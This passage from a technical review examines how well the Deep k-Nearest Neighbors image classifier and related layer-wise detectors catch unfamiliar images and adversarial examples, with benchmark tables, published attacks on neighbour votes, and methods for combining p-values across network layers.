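The advantage was less consistent on ImageNet, with k = 1,000. The four foreign datasets were iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (surface patterns), restricted to categories that ImageNet lacks. The table shows the share of foreign images accepted. The last column used contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of images with the same label and pushes others apart.

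| Foreign images | Softmax confidence | k-th-neighbour distance | k-th-neighbour distance with contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.0% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| SUN | 70.8% | 68.9% | 49.0% |
| Places | 74.0% | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| Textures | 68.0% | 10.9% | 15.6% |
| Average | 67.0% | 54.7% | 38.5% |

With an ordinarily trained network, neighbour distance beat softmax confidence on average only because of Textures. On the other three datasets, it let through 69% of the images on average, compared with 67% for softmax confidence. Contrastive training improved the results on those three by 19 to 30 percentage points, so changing the representations mattered more than replacing softmax confidence with a distance. The type of network also had a large effect. With a vision transformer, neighbour distance let through only 7% of the iNaturalist images but 40% of the textures.

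The search raised the time per image only slightly, from about 7 to 10 milliseconds. Searching a random 1% of the training images, with k reduced to 10, took almost no extra time and gave nearly the same results. Storing one representation of 2,048 numbers for every ImageNet training image takes about 10 gigabytes in total, so a 1% sample takes about 100 megabytes.

### Unfamiliar classes from a similar source

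A detector can distinguish digits from photographs by colour or sharpness. New classes from a similar source are a harder test. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but of 100 other classes. When Sun and colleagues used it as the foreign dataset for a CIFAR-10 network, their best detector wrongly accepted 39% of the images, compared with an average of 11% for the five usual datasets.

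Raghuram and colleagues compared detectors on three pairs of datasets: MNIST with NotMNIST, CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. They considered the last pair the most realistic. Their method did better than the DkNN and the trust score on all three.

The methods were judged on results with a false alarm rate below 5%. A measure covering all thresholds gives weight to settings that nobody would use, such as a detector that rejects half of all ordinary inputs. The share of foreign images in the test data was also varied.

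A Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers performed best, but it learns how to weight the layers from examples of foreign images, while the other methods used only ordinary images. To make the comparison fairer, Raghuram and colleagues trained it on half of the foreign classes and tested all the methods on the other half, together with images of random pixels. The detector still had an advantage because both halves came from the same dataset. In practice, a user rarely has a representative sample of the inputs that will cause trouble.

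How the DkNN ranks against other methods depends on the experiment. Dziedzic and colleagues found that it clearly beat an earlier version of Raghuram and colleagues' method on SVHN. Raghuram and colleagues did not use an SVHN network in their tests on foreign images, so the two findings do not conflict directly. Both groups were testing their own methods against the DkNN, which makes independent benchmarks more valuable.

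### Where neighbour distance stands in 2026

Recent benchmarks cover far more than digits and small photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 22 existing detectors on natural images, medical images (including tissue samples, videos from inside the body and brain scans) and industrial images (including almonds and wheat). The 22 included the k-th-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues but not the DkNN.

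The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution image gets a more normal score than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Layers used | Natural | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Output | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
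| k-th-neighbour distance | One late layer | 0.860 | 0.755 | 0.925 | 0.847 |
| GRAM (feature correlations) | Many | 0.875 | 0.751 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| MDS++ (Mahalanobis distance) | One late layer | 0.872 | 0.841 | 0.961 | 0.891 |
| PRISM | Many | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.939 |

Neighbour distance performs much better than softmax confidence in all three areas, but it is no longer among the best methods. It also failed on one dataset, surgical videos, where it scored 0.511, hardly better than guessing. Softmax confidence scored 0.400 there, which means foreign images usually had higher softmax confidence than ordinary ones.

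Like the DkNN, Krumpl and colleagues' method, PRISM, uses early and late layers, but it combines them before computing a score. It averages each layer's activations over the image, scales the result to length 1 and joins all the layers into one vector. It then reduces this vector to 512 dimensions and multiplies the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class by the size of the part that the reduction discarded. Either quantity can be unusually large for a foreign image. The distance alone averaged 0.922 on the large benchmarks, compared with 0.884 for MDS++, which suggests that much of the gain comes from using more layers.

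In an earlier study, *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) report that their detector also did better with many layers than with one, improving by 50% on average. They measured the share of out-of-distribution images caught at a false alarm rate of 5%.

Deciding how much weight to give each layer is difficult. Krumpl and colleagues examined a detector that learns these weights from a sample of foreign images. It relied mostly on early layers for tissue samples, on middle layers for surgical videos and on late layers for ImageNet. Even for a single network, the best weights changed with the foreign dataset used to learn them. The detector scored 0.984 on the medical images but only 0.544 on ImageNet. The DkNN needs no sample of foreign images because it gives every layer the same number of votes, but equal votes are unlikely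 to suit all these cases.

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, studied the same question in seven families of large image networks. They computed a confidence score from each layer's representation and averaged the scores over different combinations of layers. The last layer was usually the best single layer. Adding a few others often helped, and combinations of three to six layers gave the largest gains. In some larger networks, long combinations made detection worse. For a given set of ordinary data, the best combinations were similar across foreign datasets, but they changed when the ordinary data changed.

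The benefit also depended on how the network was trained. It was largest for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and very small for vision transformers trained on labelled images. The early layers of these transformers added little information because they gave almost equal probability to every class. Meza De la Jara and colleagues automatically selected the combination of layers whose scores on ordinary images were most concentrated. For one version of CLIP, this reduced the average share of foreign images accepted from 42% to 31%, although the share rose from 37% to 46% on the SUN dataset.

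These results are based on confidence scores, not neighbours, so they do not directly measure how a DkNN would behave. But they suggest that searching every layer, which was natural in networks of four or five layers, may be a poor choice in networks with dozens.

The choice of network may matter as much as the choice of layers. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several large pretrained networks on ImageNet and the same four foreign datasets that Sun and colleagues used. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, performed best by a large margin when combined with neighbour distance, and it needed no further training. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four foreign datasets. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument about the features that classifiers fail to learn, and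 the DkNN takes its representations from such a classifier.

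## Adversarial examples, with and without knowledge of the defence

When an attack targets only the underlying network, the DkNN often restores the correct label or gives the wrong one low credibility. An attacker who also targets the neighbour search can change nearly all of the DkNN's predictions on handwritten digits. A credibility threshold that catches most of these attacks also rejects about 8% of ordinary images.

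### Attacks aimed at the network alone

Papernot and McDaniel began with three standard attacks that do not account for the neighbour search. All three use the gradient of the network's error, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the error.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit.
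- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change in L2 norm that makes the network give a wrong label.

The table shows what share of the attacked images each classifier still labelled correctly. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Attack | Largest change per pixel | Network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
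| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | no limit | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | no limit | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | no limit | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The DkNN did better than the network in all nine tests. Against FGSM and BIM, however, it still misclassified most images in every case except FGSM on MNIST.

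### Why the smallest changes were the easiest to undo

The Carlini-Wagner attack was the most effective against the network on GTSRB and the least effective against the DkNN on all three datasets. Papernot and McDaniel required it only to change the network's answer, not to do so by any margin. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* describes a later test on the same network design, in which the attack's changes to MNIST images had an average L2 size of 1.4. By comparison, an FGSM attack that changes all 784 pixels by 0.25 has an L2 size of 7.

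A very small change to an image barely alters its representation in the early layers, so most of its neighbours there still have the original label. If an attack on the MNIST version replaces all 75 neighbours in the last layer with images of another class but barely affects the other three layers, the original label still wins by about 225 votes to 75.

BIM uses more of the allowed change and pushes the image further towards a wrong class. Papernot and McDaniel suspect that these images contain some real characteristics of that class, which would also explain why they often fool networks other than the one they were made for.

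The high recovery rates therefore depend on the attacker stopping as soon as the network gives a wrong answer. An attacker who made a slightly larger change could push the image well past that point, and the DkNN would probably recover far fewer labels.

### Neighbour labels from layer to layer

Papernot and McDaniel counted the different labels among each image's 75 neighbours at each layer of the network. The count fell towards the output for both ordinary and attacked images, because later layers separate the classes better. In the early layers, the neighbours of attacked images had a greater number of different labels than those of ordinary images.

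In these experiments, the pattern was less clear than in the example of the panda and the school bus, because the early neighbours of an attacked image came from a wider mix of classes. Papernot and McDaniel conclude that the perturbation first makes the image ambiguous, and that this ambiguity grows through the layers until the network misclassifies the image.

They also counted how many neighbours had the label the network predicted. Attacked images had fewer such neighbours than ordinary ones, especially under the Carlini-Wagner attack. They propose using this number to measure an attack's strength. An attack that gives an image many neighbours of the wrong class is harder to detect, and they expect it to work on other networks more often.

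### Credibility against attacks that ignore the DkNN

Most of the DkNN's remaining errors had low credibility. On attacked traffic signs, credibility was usually below 0.5, while the network often gave FGSM and BIM images a softmax confidence above 0.9. When an attacked image had high credibility, the DkNN had often classified it correctly.

Nearly half of all ordinary images can have a credibility below 0.5, so a score that low doesn't justify rejecting an image. A fairer test sets the thresholds so that all methods accept the same share of ordinary images, as Dziedzic and colleagues did for foreign images. They ran the same comparison on images attacked with FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of BIM. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and FashionMNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and GTSRB. The table shows the share of attacked images that each method accepted.

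| Dataset | Attack | Softmax confidence | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 68.0% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| FashionMNIST | FGSM | 93.3% | 67.2% | 58.9% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 82.8% | 48.5% | 50.2% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 48.9% | 41.7% | 37.9% |
| MNIST | PGD | 99.9% | 64.6% | 51.8% |
| FashionMNIST | PGD | 100% | 69.3% | 57.5% |
| SVHN | PGD | 100% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| GTSRB | PGD | 100% | 85.0% | 82.6% |

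Under PGD, the DkNN accepted 65% of the attacked MNIST images and 95% of the attacked SVHN images. It classified only 1.4% and 3.0% of the accepted images correctly, so about 64% of all attacked MNIST images and 92% of all attacked SVHN images passed the check with a wrong label. Softmax confidence did even worse, but the DkNN's check was still of little use on SVHN.

These results look worse than those of 2018 partly because the thresholds were low. On MNIST, the credibility threshold was 0.05, so an attacked image with a credibility of 0.1 would pass, even though it looks suspicious in a reliability diagram. Larger perturbations cannot explain the SVHN result, since the perturbation limit was 0.03, compared with 0.05 in 2018.

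*Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System based on a Secondary Classical Machine Learning Verification* (2023) compares the DkNN with several other detectors and also reports a gap between one-step and many-step attacks. The DkNN's area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for FGSM, a one-step attack, but only in the low 0.70s for PGD, which takes many steps. Neither attack was designed to avoid detection.

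### The first adaptive test

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. For theirs, Papernot and McDaniel used a method by Sabour and colleagues that alters an image until its representation at one layer of the network nearly matches that of a chosen image from another class. They targeted the first layer, reasoning that an attacker must change the neighbours there too. For each image, they chose the target whose first-layer representation was already closest, and assumed that the attacker knew the training set.

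The attack changed the DkNN's prediction on 19.6% of MNIST images when each pixel could change by at most 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images when the limit was 0.1. These figures include changed predictions of any credibility. Papernot and McDaniel still described the DkNN as robust to this attack, because they thought a person would also read the successful images differently. They judged every example they showed to be either ambiguous or altered so much that it now showed the digit the DkNN predicted.

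Dziedzic and colleagues later used the same kind of attack and also took credibility into account. With their matched thresholds, the DkNN accepted 44% of the attacked MNIST images but classified most of these correctly, so about 12% of all attacked images were accepted with a wrong label. This share was about 34% on FashionMNIST, 43% on SVHN and 46% on GTSRB.

Matching a representation is an indirect way to attack a vote. Sitawarin and Wagner point out that the attacker only needs a large share of the image's neighbours to belong to another class, and that the image need not resemble one particular target at every layer. The attacker can even lose every vote from the first layer, because the other three layers of the MNIST network supply 225 of the 300 votes.

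### Attacking the whole vote

A neighbour vote is hard to attack with gradients because each training image counts either fully or not at all. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the count unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this all-or-nothing count with a smooth approximation. Their attack then changed the input so that its representations at all layers moved at once towards those of a group of training images from another class.

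They assumed the attacker knows the network, the training set, the calibration set and the value of k. They tested only MNIST, since earlier research suggested that other tasks are easier to attack. The table compares their attack with the 2018 feature-matching attack. The last two columns are averages over the successful attacks, except in the first row.

| Attack | Limit | DkNN accuracy | L2 size of change | Credibility |
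|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.8% | | 0.66 |
| Feature matching | 0.2 per pixel | 88.9% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Neighbour attack | 0.2 per pixel | 17.4% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Feature matching | L2 of about 3.5 | 50.0% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Neighbour attack | L2 of about 3.5 | 0.6% | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| Neighbour attack | L2 kept small, no fixed limit | 0.0% | 2.16 | 0.05 |

With the same limit of 0.2 per pixel, the DkNN's accuracy was 89% under feature matching and 17% under the neighbour attack. At a limit of 0.3, the neighbour attack reduced accuracy to zero. The DkNN's apparent robustness on MNIST in 2018 was therefore largely due to a weak attack.

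The last two rows show that an attacker can get higher credibility by making larger changes. Changes with an average L2 size of 2.16 made the DkNN misclassify every image, but with an average credibility of only 0.05. When the attack could make changes of about 3.4, average credibility rose to 0.38.

In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to approximate the distribution of the neighbours' labels, which gave standard attacks a gradient to follow. With this gradient, the DkNN's accuracy under BIM fell from 16.8% to 6.0% on MNIST, from 17.9% to 10.2% on SVHN and from 16.3% to 12.9% on FashionMNIST.

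Their attack also achieved higher credibility. In one setting on MNIST, the attacked images had an average credibility of 0.46 and an average L2 change of 3.0. In another, the attack brought accuracy below 6% with an average L2 change of 1.49. A later attack designed to minimise the L2 change needed a larger one, 1.75, so the papers' distances may not be directly comparable.

The DkNN is more useful when the attacker does not have the network. Li, Chen and colleagues made MNIST images to fool one network, then tested them on another, LeNet5. The attacker knew about neighbour search but did not have LeNet5's weights. On images made with their version of BIM, LeNet5 alone classified 47.6% correctly, while a DkNN built on it classified 70.0% correctly.

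### The price of a credibility threshold

Sitawarin and Wagner also tested whether credibility scores could detect their attack. Most of the attacked images scored below 0.1, so they tried rejecting every image below that threshold, which cuts accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.8% to 91.2%. The attacked images still passed 28% of the time when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2, and 43% of the time when it could change each by up to 0.3.

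The loss on ordinary digits is within the roughly 10% of false alarms that the conformal bound allows. Because credibility is a rank, a more accurate network would not remove this loss. Only lowering the threshold would reduce it, and that lets more attacks through.

The results of Li, Chen and colleagues show the same trade-off at a much higher threshold. Rejecting images with a credibility below 0.5 caught 71% of their attacks but also rejected 47.5% of ordinary digits, again just under the bound.

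The pass rates probably understate the risk. Sitawarin and Wagner designed their attack to keep changes small and did not try to maximise credibility. They expected simple tuning to raise credibility. An attacker who has the calibration set can also compute an image's credibility before submitting it. If any misclassified image will do, the attacker can prepare several and submit only one that passes.

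Sitawarin and Wagner still considered credibility a more robust warning than softmax confidence, and thought that the DkNN held promise.

### How large a change the DkNN requires

Another way to measure robustness is to find the smallest change that produces an error. The two researchers improved their attack for this purpose in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*. The new version updates its choice of training images as the input changes and tries several starting points. The table gives the average L2 size of the change needed for each model, measured on 100 MNIST images.

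| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 98.8% | 1.40 |
| DkNN | 98.8% | 1.75 |
| Neighbour vote in one late layer | 99.1% | 1.52 |
| System of Dubey and colleagues | 98.4% | 1.26 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.5% | 2.83 |
| DkNN on the adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.46 |

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, doubled the change needed to fool the network, while the DkNN increased it by only a quarter. However, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary images by more than two percentage points, and the DkNN did not reduce it. Combining the two gave intermediate results for both accuracy and robustness. The comparison is not exact, because the plain networks were tested with the Carlini-Wagner attack and the others with the neighbour attack.

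All these distances are upper limits, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. The smallest successful change can be computed exactly only in simple cases, such as a vote with k = 1 on raw pixels. In a test that separated 3s from 5s, it averaged 2.48. The average was 2.75 with the improved attack and 3.43 with the 2019 attack, which overestimated robustness by 11% and 39%. The error for a full DkNN could be smaller or larger.

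The better attack undermined an earlier claim by the same researchers. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* had presented a neighbour vote in a single layer as stronger than the best existing defences against L2 attacks. With an ordinarily trained network, the earlier attack needed an average change of about 2.1, and the new one needed 1.5. After the new tests, the researchers concluded that none of the neighbour-based defences was more robust than adversarial training.

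The 2019 experiments also showed that accurate nearest-neighbour classification of ordinary images does not ensure robustness. Training a network to group images of the same class more tightly produced the highest accuracy of the representations tested, 99.4%, but the smallest change needed to fool the classifier, 1.71. Representations from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input without using labels, required a change of 3.07 but reached only 95.1% accuracy.

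A nearest-neighbour prediction can also be guaranteed not to change under small changes to the input, if the network limits how far they can move the representation. Suppose the representation never moves further than the input does, and the nearest training image of the predicted class is 1 unit away while the nearest of any other class is 3 units away. The input must then change by at least 1 unit before the nearest neighbour can belong to another class. Using such a network with k = 1, Sitawarin and Wagner could guarantee the predictions for 80% of test digits against any L2 change of up to 0.5, and for 36% against any change of up to 1. The guarantee does not extend to a DkNN on an ordinary network.

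### Did the successful images change their meaning?

If an attack changes a 3 so that it really looks like a 5, then "5" is the right answer. Papernot and McDaniel's reply to the results of their own adaptive test therefore matters, because it would mean that many of the attack's successes were correct predictions.

Sitawarin and Wagner's images support this reply for some L2 attacks. These attacks often changed a meaningful stroke, for instance by removing part of the line that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. Some of the attacked 4s had closed tops and might pass for 9s. But the attacks that limited the change to each pixel usually spread it over the whole image without noticeably altering what the image showed. Papernot and McDaniel had used the same kind of limit, so the neighbour attack produced images that their reply does not cover.

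Both pairs of researchers judged the images themselves. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, which Papernot co-authored. They tried to turn MNIST digits into other digits without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount, sometimes with a program and sometimes by hand. They asked 40 people to label the results, and counted a change as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

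| Largest change per pixel | Changed by a program | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a limit of 0.3, even deliberate attempts changed the meaning of only about a quarter of the digits. The neighbour attack made the DkNN misclassify every digit at that limit and about 83% at 0.2, where there is less room to change the meaning, so changed meaning is unlikely to explain most of its successes. This is not certain, because the human study did not count images that had merely become ambiguous, and a more skilful editor might have changed more digits.

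The reply is more plausible for SVHN, where Papernot and McDaniel allowed changes of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of about that size reliably fooled people who labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. Small colour images may therefore lose their meaning under smaller changes than black-and-white digits do. To settle the question for SVHN, people would have to label the attacked images.

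The strongest support for the DkNN comes from attacks that also had to achieve high credibility. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, the attack needed an average L2 change of 3.39 for about 98% of the neighbours to have the wrong label, which corresponds to a credibility of at least 0.275. For a credibility of 1, it needed 4.03. A change of 3.39 is equivalent in L2 to turning 11 or 12 black pixels white. The paper reports that the changes were clearly visible and contained features of the wrong digit. It concludes that credibility might be a good filter for L2 attacks on MNIST, but warns that a better attack could disprove this.

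Dziedzic and colleagues also report that feature matching usually makes the other digit visible in the background. They cite both papers by Sitawarin and Wagner as confirmation, but the 2019 paper describes attacks that limit the change to each pixel quite differently.

Papernot and McDaniel also concluded more generally that a fixed norm is a poor definition of a harmless change. The human study supports this. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier that provably keeps its correct prediction on 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On images changed within that limit, it agreed with the human labels in 63% of cases when a program had made the changes, but in only 12% when a person had. It kept the old label even when the changed image showed another digit. A classifier should therefore not be penalised for changing its answer when an image's meaning changes,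 but the DkNN also changes its answer on many images that still look the same.

### Later evaluations

Raghuram and colleagues designed an attack on neighbour counts across layers. It reduces the weight of training images from the original class near the input and increases the weight of images from a target class. They assumed the attacker has the network but knows only part of the detection method. Across this attack and several standard ones, the DkNN performed well in some cases and failed in others. Their own detector did better than the DkNN in almost all cases.

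Later comparisons suggest that the early layers may not help. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) cites an earlier finding that the DkNN detects attacks best when it uses only the penultimate layer, whereas three other detectors do best with all hidden layers. This casts doubt on the original argument for the DkNN, which relies on comparing early layers with late ones. The noise that early layers add to the pooled vote may explain the finding.

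*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a similar result for other detectors. In tests on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an older image network, five of six detectors worked best on average over 16 attacks when they used the penultimate layer alone. Joining the activations of all hidden layers into one vector did not help them. A separate detector that measures Mahalanobis distance at several layers did better than any of the six, but it learns how to weight its layers from examples of each attack. Several layers may therefore contain useful evidence that a detector misses when it weights them equally.

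Nearest-neighbour detectors can achieve high scores against standard attacks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), one such detector had an area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-10 of 0.98 against PGD, 0.88 against FGSM and 0.97 against AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks. These attacks target only the classifier, so the scores do not measure how well the detector would work against an attacker who also tried to evade it.

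*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) shows how much an attacker can gain by accounting for a related detector, based on Mahalanobis distance. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught every manipulated image when the attacker ignored it. Once the attacker added a small penalty for distance from the training data, the detector caught none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. A second detector, fitted to different data, failed in the same way, so the attacker did not need to know the detector's exact parameters.

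The images in that experiment had unusually large changes, with an L2 norm of about 12, and the detector did not count neighbours, so the result does not give a detection rate for the DkNN. But it suggests that keeping the training and calibration data secret would offer little protection if an attacker can collect similar data and build a substitute.

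## Testing each layer separately

The DkNN adds up the votes from all layers before it scores an input, so the score does not depend on which layers disagreed. Several later detectors test each layer separately. They compute a statistic at each layer, turn it into a p-value by comparing it with the values for ordinary inputs at the same layer, and then combine the p-values. If an input has strong support at one layer and almost none at another, the result at the second layer can be enough to flag the input.

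### Two inputs with nine votes each

The small DkNN from the earlier examples finds five neighbours at each of three layers. It gave an attacked input and an ambiguous one the same credibility because both had nine B neighbours in total.

Suppose a detector compares a new input with 100 calibration examples of class B at each layer. The p-value at a layer is the share of those examples that have as many B neighbours there as the new input, or fewer.

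| | Attacked input: B neighbours | p-value | Ambiguous input: B neighbours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Layer 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.12 |

The ambiguous input is not very unusual at any layer. The attacked input has perfect support at the last layer, but at the first layer only 1 in 100 ordinary B inputs has as little support as it does.

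Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the same argument with two scores that are independent and normally distributed for ordinary inputs. If a foreign input raises one score by a standard deviation and lowers the other by the same amount, the distribution of their sum does not change. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a test on the sum catches 5% of such inputs, which is no better than chance, while separate tests catch about 17%. But if both scores rise by one standard deviation, the sum catches 41% and the separate tests only 32%. Separate tests are therefore better unless all layers shift in the same direction.

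### Combining the p-values

A detector cannot simply flag every input that has a p-value of at most 0.05 at some layer. With three layers, up to 15% of ordinary inputs would meet that condition. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, compare several ways of merging K p-values into one:

- The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by K.
- Fisher's method multiplies all the p-values together and works out how often independent p-values would have a product that small. In practice, it compares −2 Σ ln pᵢ with a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom.
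- The harmonic mean, K / Σ(1/pᵢ), depends mostly on the smallest p-values. It needs a correction factor, which is about 2.5 for three p-values.
- The doubled average is twice the ordinary mean.

The choice matters a great deal for the two inputs above.

| Method | Attacked input | Ambiguous input |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Fisher | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Harmonic mean, corrected | 0.07 | 0.45 |
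| Doubled average | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The first three methods rank the attacked input as more suspicious. The doubled average reverses the order, because the p-value of 1.00 at the last layer outweighs the 0.01 at the first. With three layers, a single p-value of 1 keeps the doubled average above 0.66, however small the other two are.

### Why dependence matters for Fisher's method

Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, but those from a network's layers are not, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output. An ordinary input that looks slightly odd at the second layer will often look slightly odd at the third and fourth, and Fisher's method counts the same oddity several times.

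In the extreme case of dependence, four layers always give identical p-values. One in ten ordinary inputs then has a p-value of 0.10 or less at every layer, but Fisher's method combines four p-values of 0.10 into 0.018. A threshold of 0.05 on the combined p-value would flag about 14% of ordinary inputs, and a threshold of 0.01 about 8%. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) explains that a combined p-value that assumes independence effectively tests that assumption along with the original hypothesis.

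The doubled average of the p-values remains valid however the layers depend on each other. Suppose that the average is at most t for a share q of ordinary inputs. A valid p-value cannot be small too often, so each layer's p-value has a mean of at least q/2 over these inputs. The mean of an average is the average of the means, whether or not the layers are dependent, so the average over the layers also has a mean of at least q/2. But the average is at most t on all of these inputs, so q/2 ≤ t, and q ≤ 2t.

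The factor of 2 is also necessary. If a p-value p₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and p₂ equals 0.10 − p₁ when p₁ is below 0.10 and p₁ otherwise, then p₂ is spread evenly too, but the average of the two is exactly 0.05 for 10% of inputs.

The harmonic mean falls between these two methods. According to *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020), it is approximately valid at very small significance levels if the dependence is mild. It needs the correction factor to be guaranteed valid under any dependence.

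A detector can also avoid the problem by calibrating the combined score. It computes Fisher's product for a set of ordinary examples that it has not used for anything else, and ranks the new input's product among theirs. This rank gives a valid conformal p-value, because the product is itself a nonconformity score. Dependence between layers can then make the detector less sensitive, but it cannot raise the false alarm rate.

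### JTLA: unusual mixtures of labels

Raghuram and colleagues call their detector JTLA, for joint statistical testing across layers for anomalies. Like the DkNN, it uses the labels of the nearest neighbours, but it takes the whole mixture of labels into account. It searches for neighbours among labelled examples that were not used to train the network, and treats the raw input as another layer.

For each layer and class, JTLA first estimates the typical share πᵢ of neighbours with each label i. If a new input has kᵢ neighbours with label i out of k, its statistic is

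T = Σᵢ kᵢ ln(kᵢ / (k πᵢ)).

This is a likelihood-ratio statistic for a multinomial distribution, which describes repeated draws from a fixed set of labels. It is 0 when the mixture is typical and grows as the mixture becomes less typical. If the neighbours of ordinary Bs at the first layer are typically 20% A, 60% B and 20% C, the attacked input, with four As and one B, scores 4 ln 4 + ln(1/3), or about 4.4. The ambiguous input, with two As and three Bs, scores about 1.4.

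An input whose five neighbours at that layer are all Bs would score 2.6, higher than the ambiguous input, because such complete agreement is unusual there. The DkNN would count that agreement as perfect support for B. At a late layer, where nearly all neighbours of a typical B are Bs, an input with five B neighbours would score close to 0.

At each layer, JTLA computes this statistic once against ordinary inputs that the network assigned to the predicted class, and once for each class against ordinary inputs that truly belong to it. With ten classes, this gives 11 statistics per layer. JTLA turns each into a p-value by ranking it among the same statistics for the corresponding ordinary inputs.

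Raghuram and colleagues' method can also test pairs of layers, using the share of ordinary inputs whose statistics are at least as high as the test input's at both layers. This share can reveal a rare combination of values even when neither value is rare alone. Raghuram and colleagues treat the share as a p-value, but it generally isn't one. If the statistics at two layers were independent, the share would be 0.05 or lower for about 20% of ordinary inputs, whereas a valid p-value would be that low for at most 5%.

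JTLA combines the p-values for each class with Fisher's method or the harmonic mean. It then applies a different scoring rule depending on the type of input it is looking for. Write q for the combined p-value of the predicted class and r for the largest combined p-value among the other classes:

- adversarial score = ln(r / q)
- foreign score = −ln q

An adversarial example should fit its predicted class badly and its original class well, so q should be low and r high. A foreign input has no original class, so only q matters. Some invented values show the difference.

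| Input | q | r | Adversarial score | Foreign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly classified | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.9 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial | 0.002 | 0.40 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Foreign, fits no class | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

An ordinary input that the network misclassifies may fit both its predicted and its true class, which gives it a middling adversarial score.

JTLA ignores the dependence between layers when it combines the p-values, so its final output is not a valid p-value, as Haroush and colleagues point out. This has little effect on how the detector works, because JTLA sets its alarm threshold from the scores of ordinary examples. However, it uses the same examples to estimate the typical shares and the p-values, so the actual false alarm rate may be somewhat higher than intended.

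### How JTLA compares with other detectors

Raghuram and colleagues compared JTLA with the DkNN, the trust score and three other detectors. Two of these, the Mahalanobis detector and one based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), are trained on attacked examples. LID estimates how many dimensions the data fill around an input. The third, Odds, adds noise to the input and checks how the logits change.

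On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, JTLA detected attacks better than the five other methods in nearly every test. LID did badly in almost every test, and the Mahalanobis detector and Odds were inconsistent. On MNIST, Odds and the trust score sometimes matched or beat JTLA. JTLA processed one fold of the CIFAR-10 data in less than 3 minutes, while the DkNN took 12 minutes, mainly because JTLA reduces the dimensions of the representations first.

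The researchers also removed or replaced parts of JTLA. The table gives average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are genuine as the threshold varies and is 1 for a perfect detector. The attack was a very weak version of PGD that changed each pixel by at most 1/255.

| Version of JTLA | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers and pairs, Fisher's method | 0.738 | 0.771 |
| Without pairs of layers | 0.739 | 0.773 |
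| Harmonic mean instead of Fisher's method | 0.730 | 0.761 |
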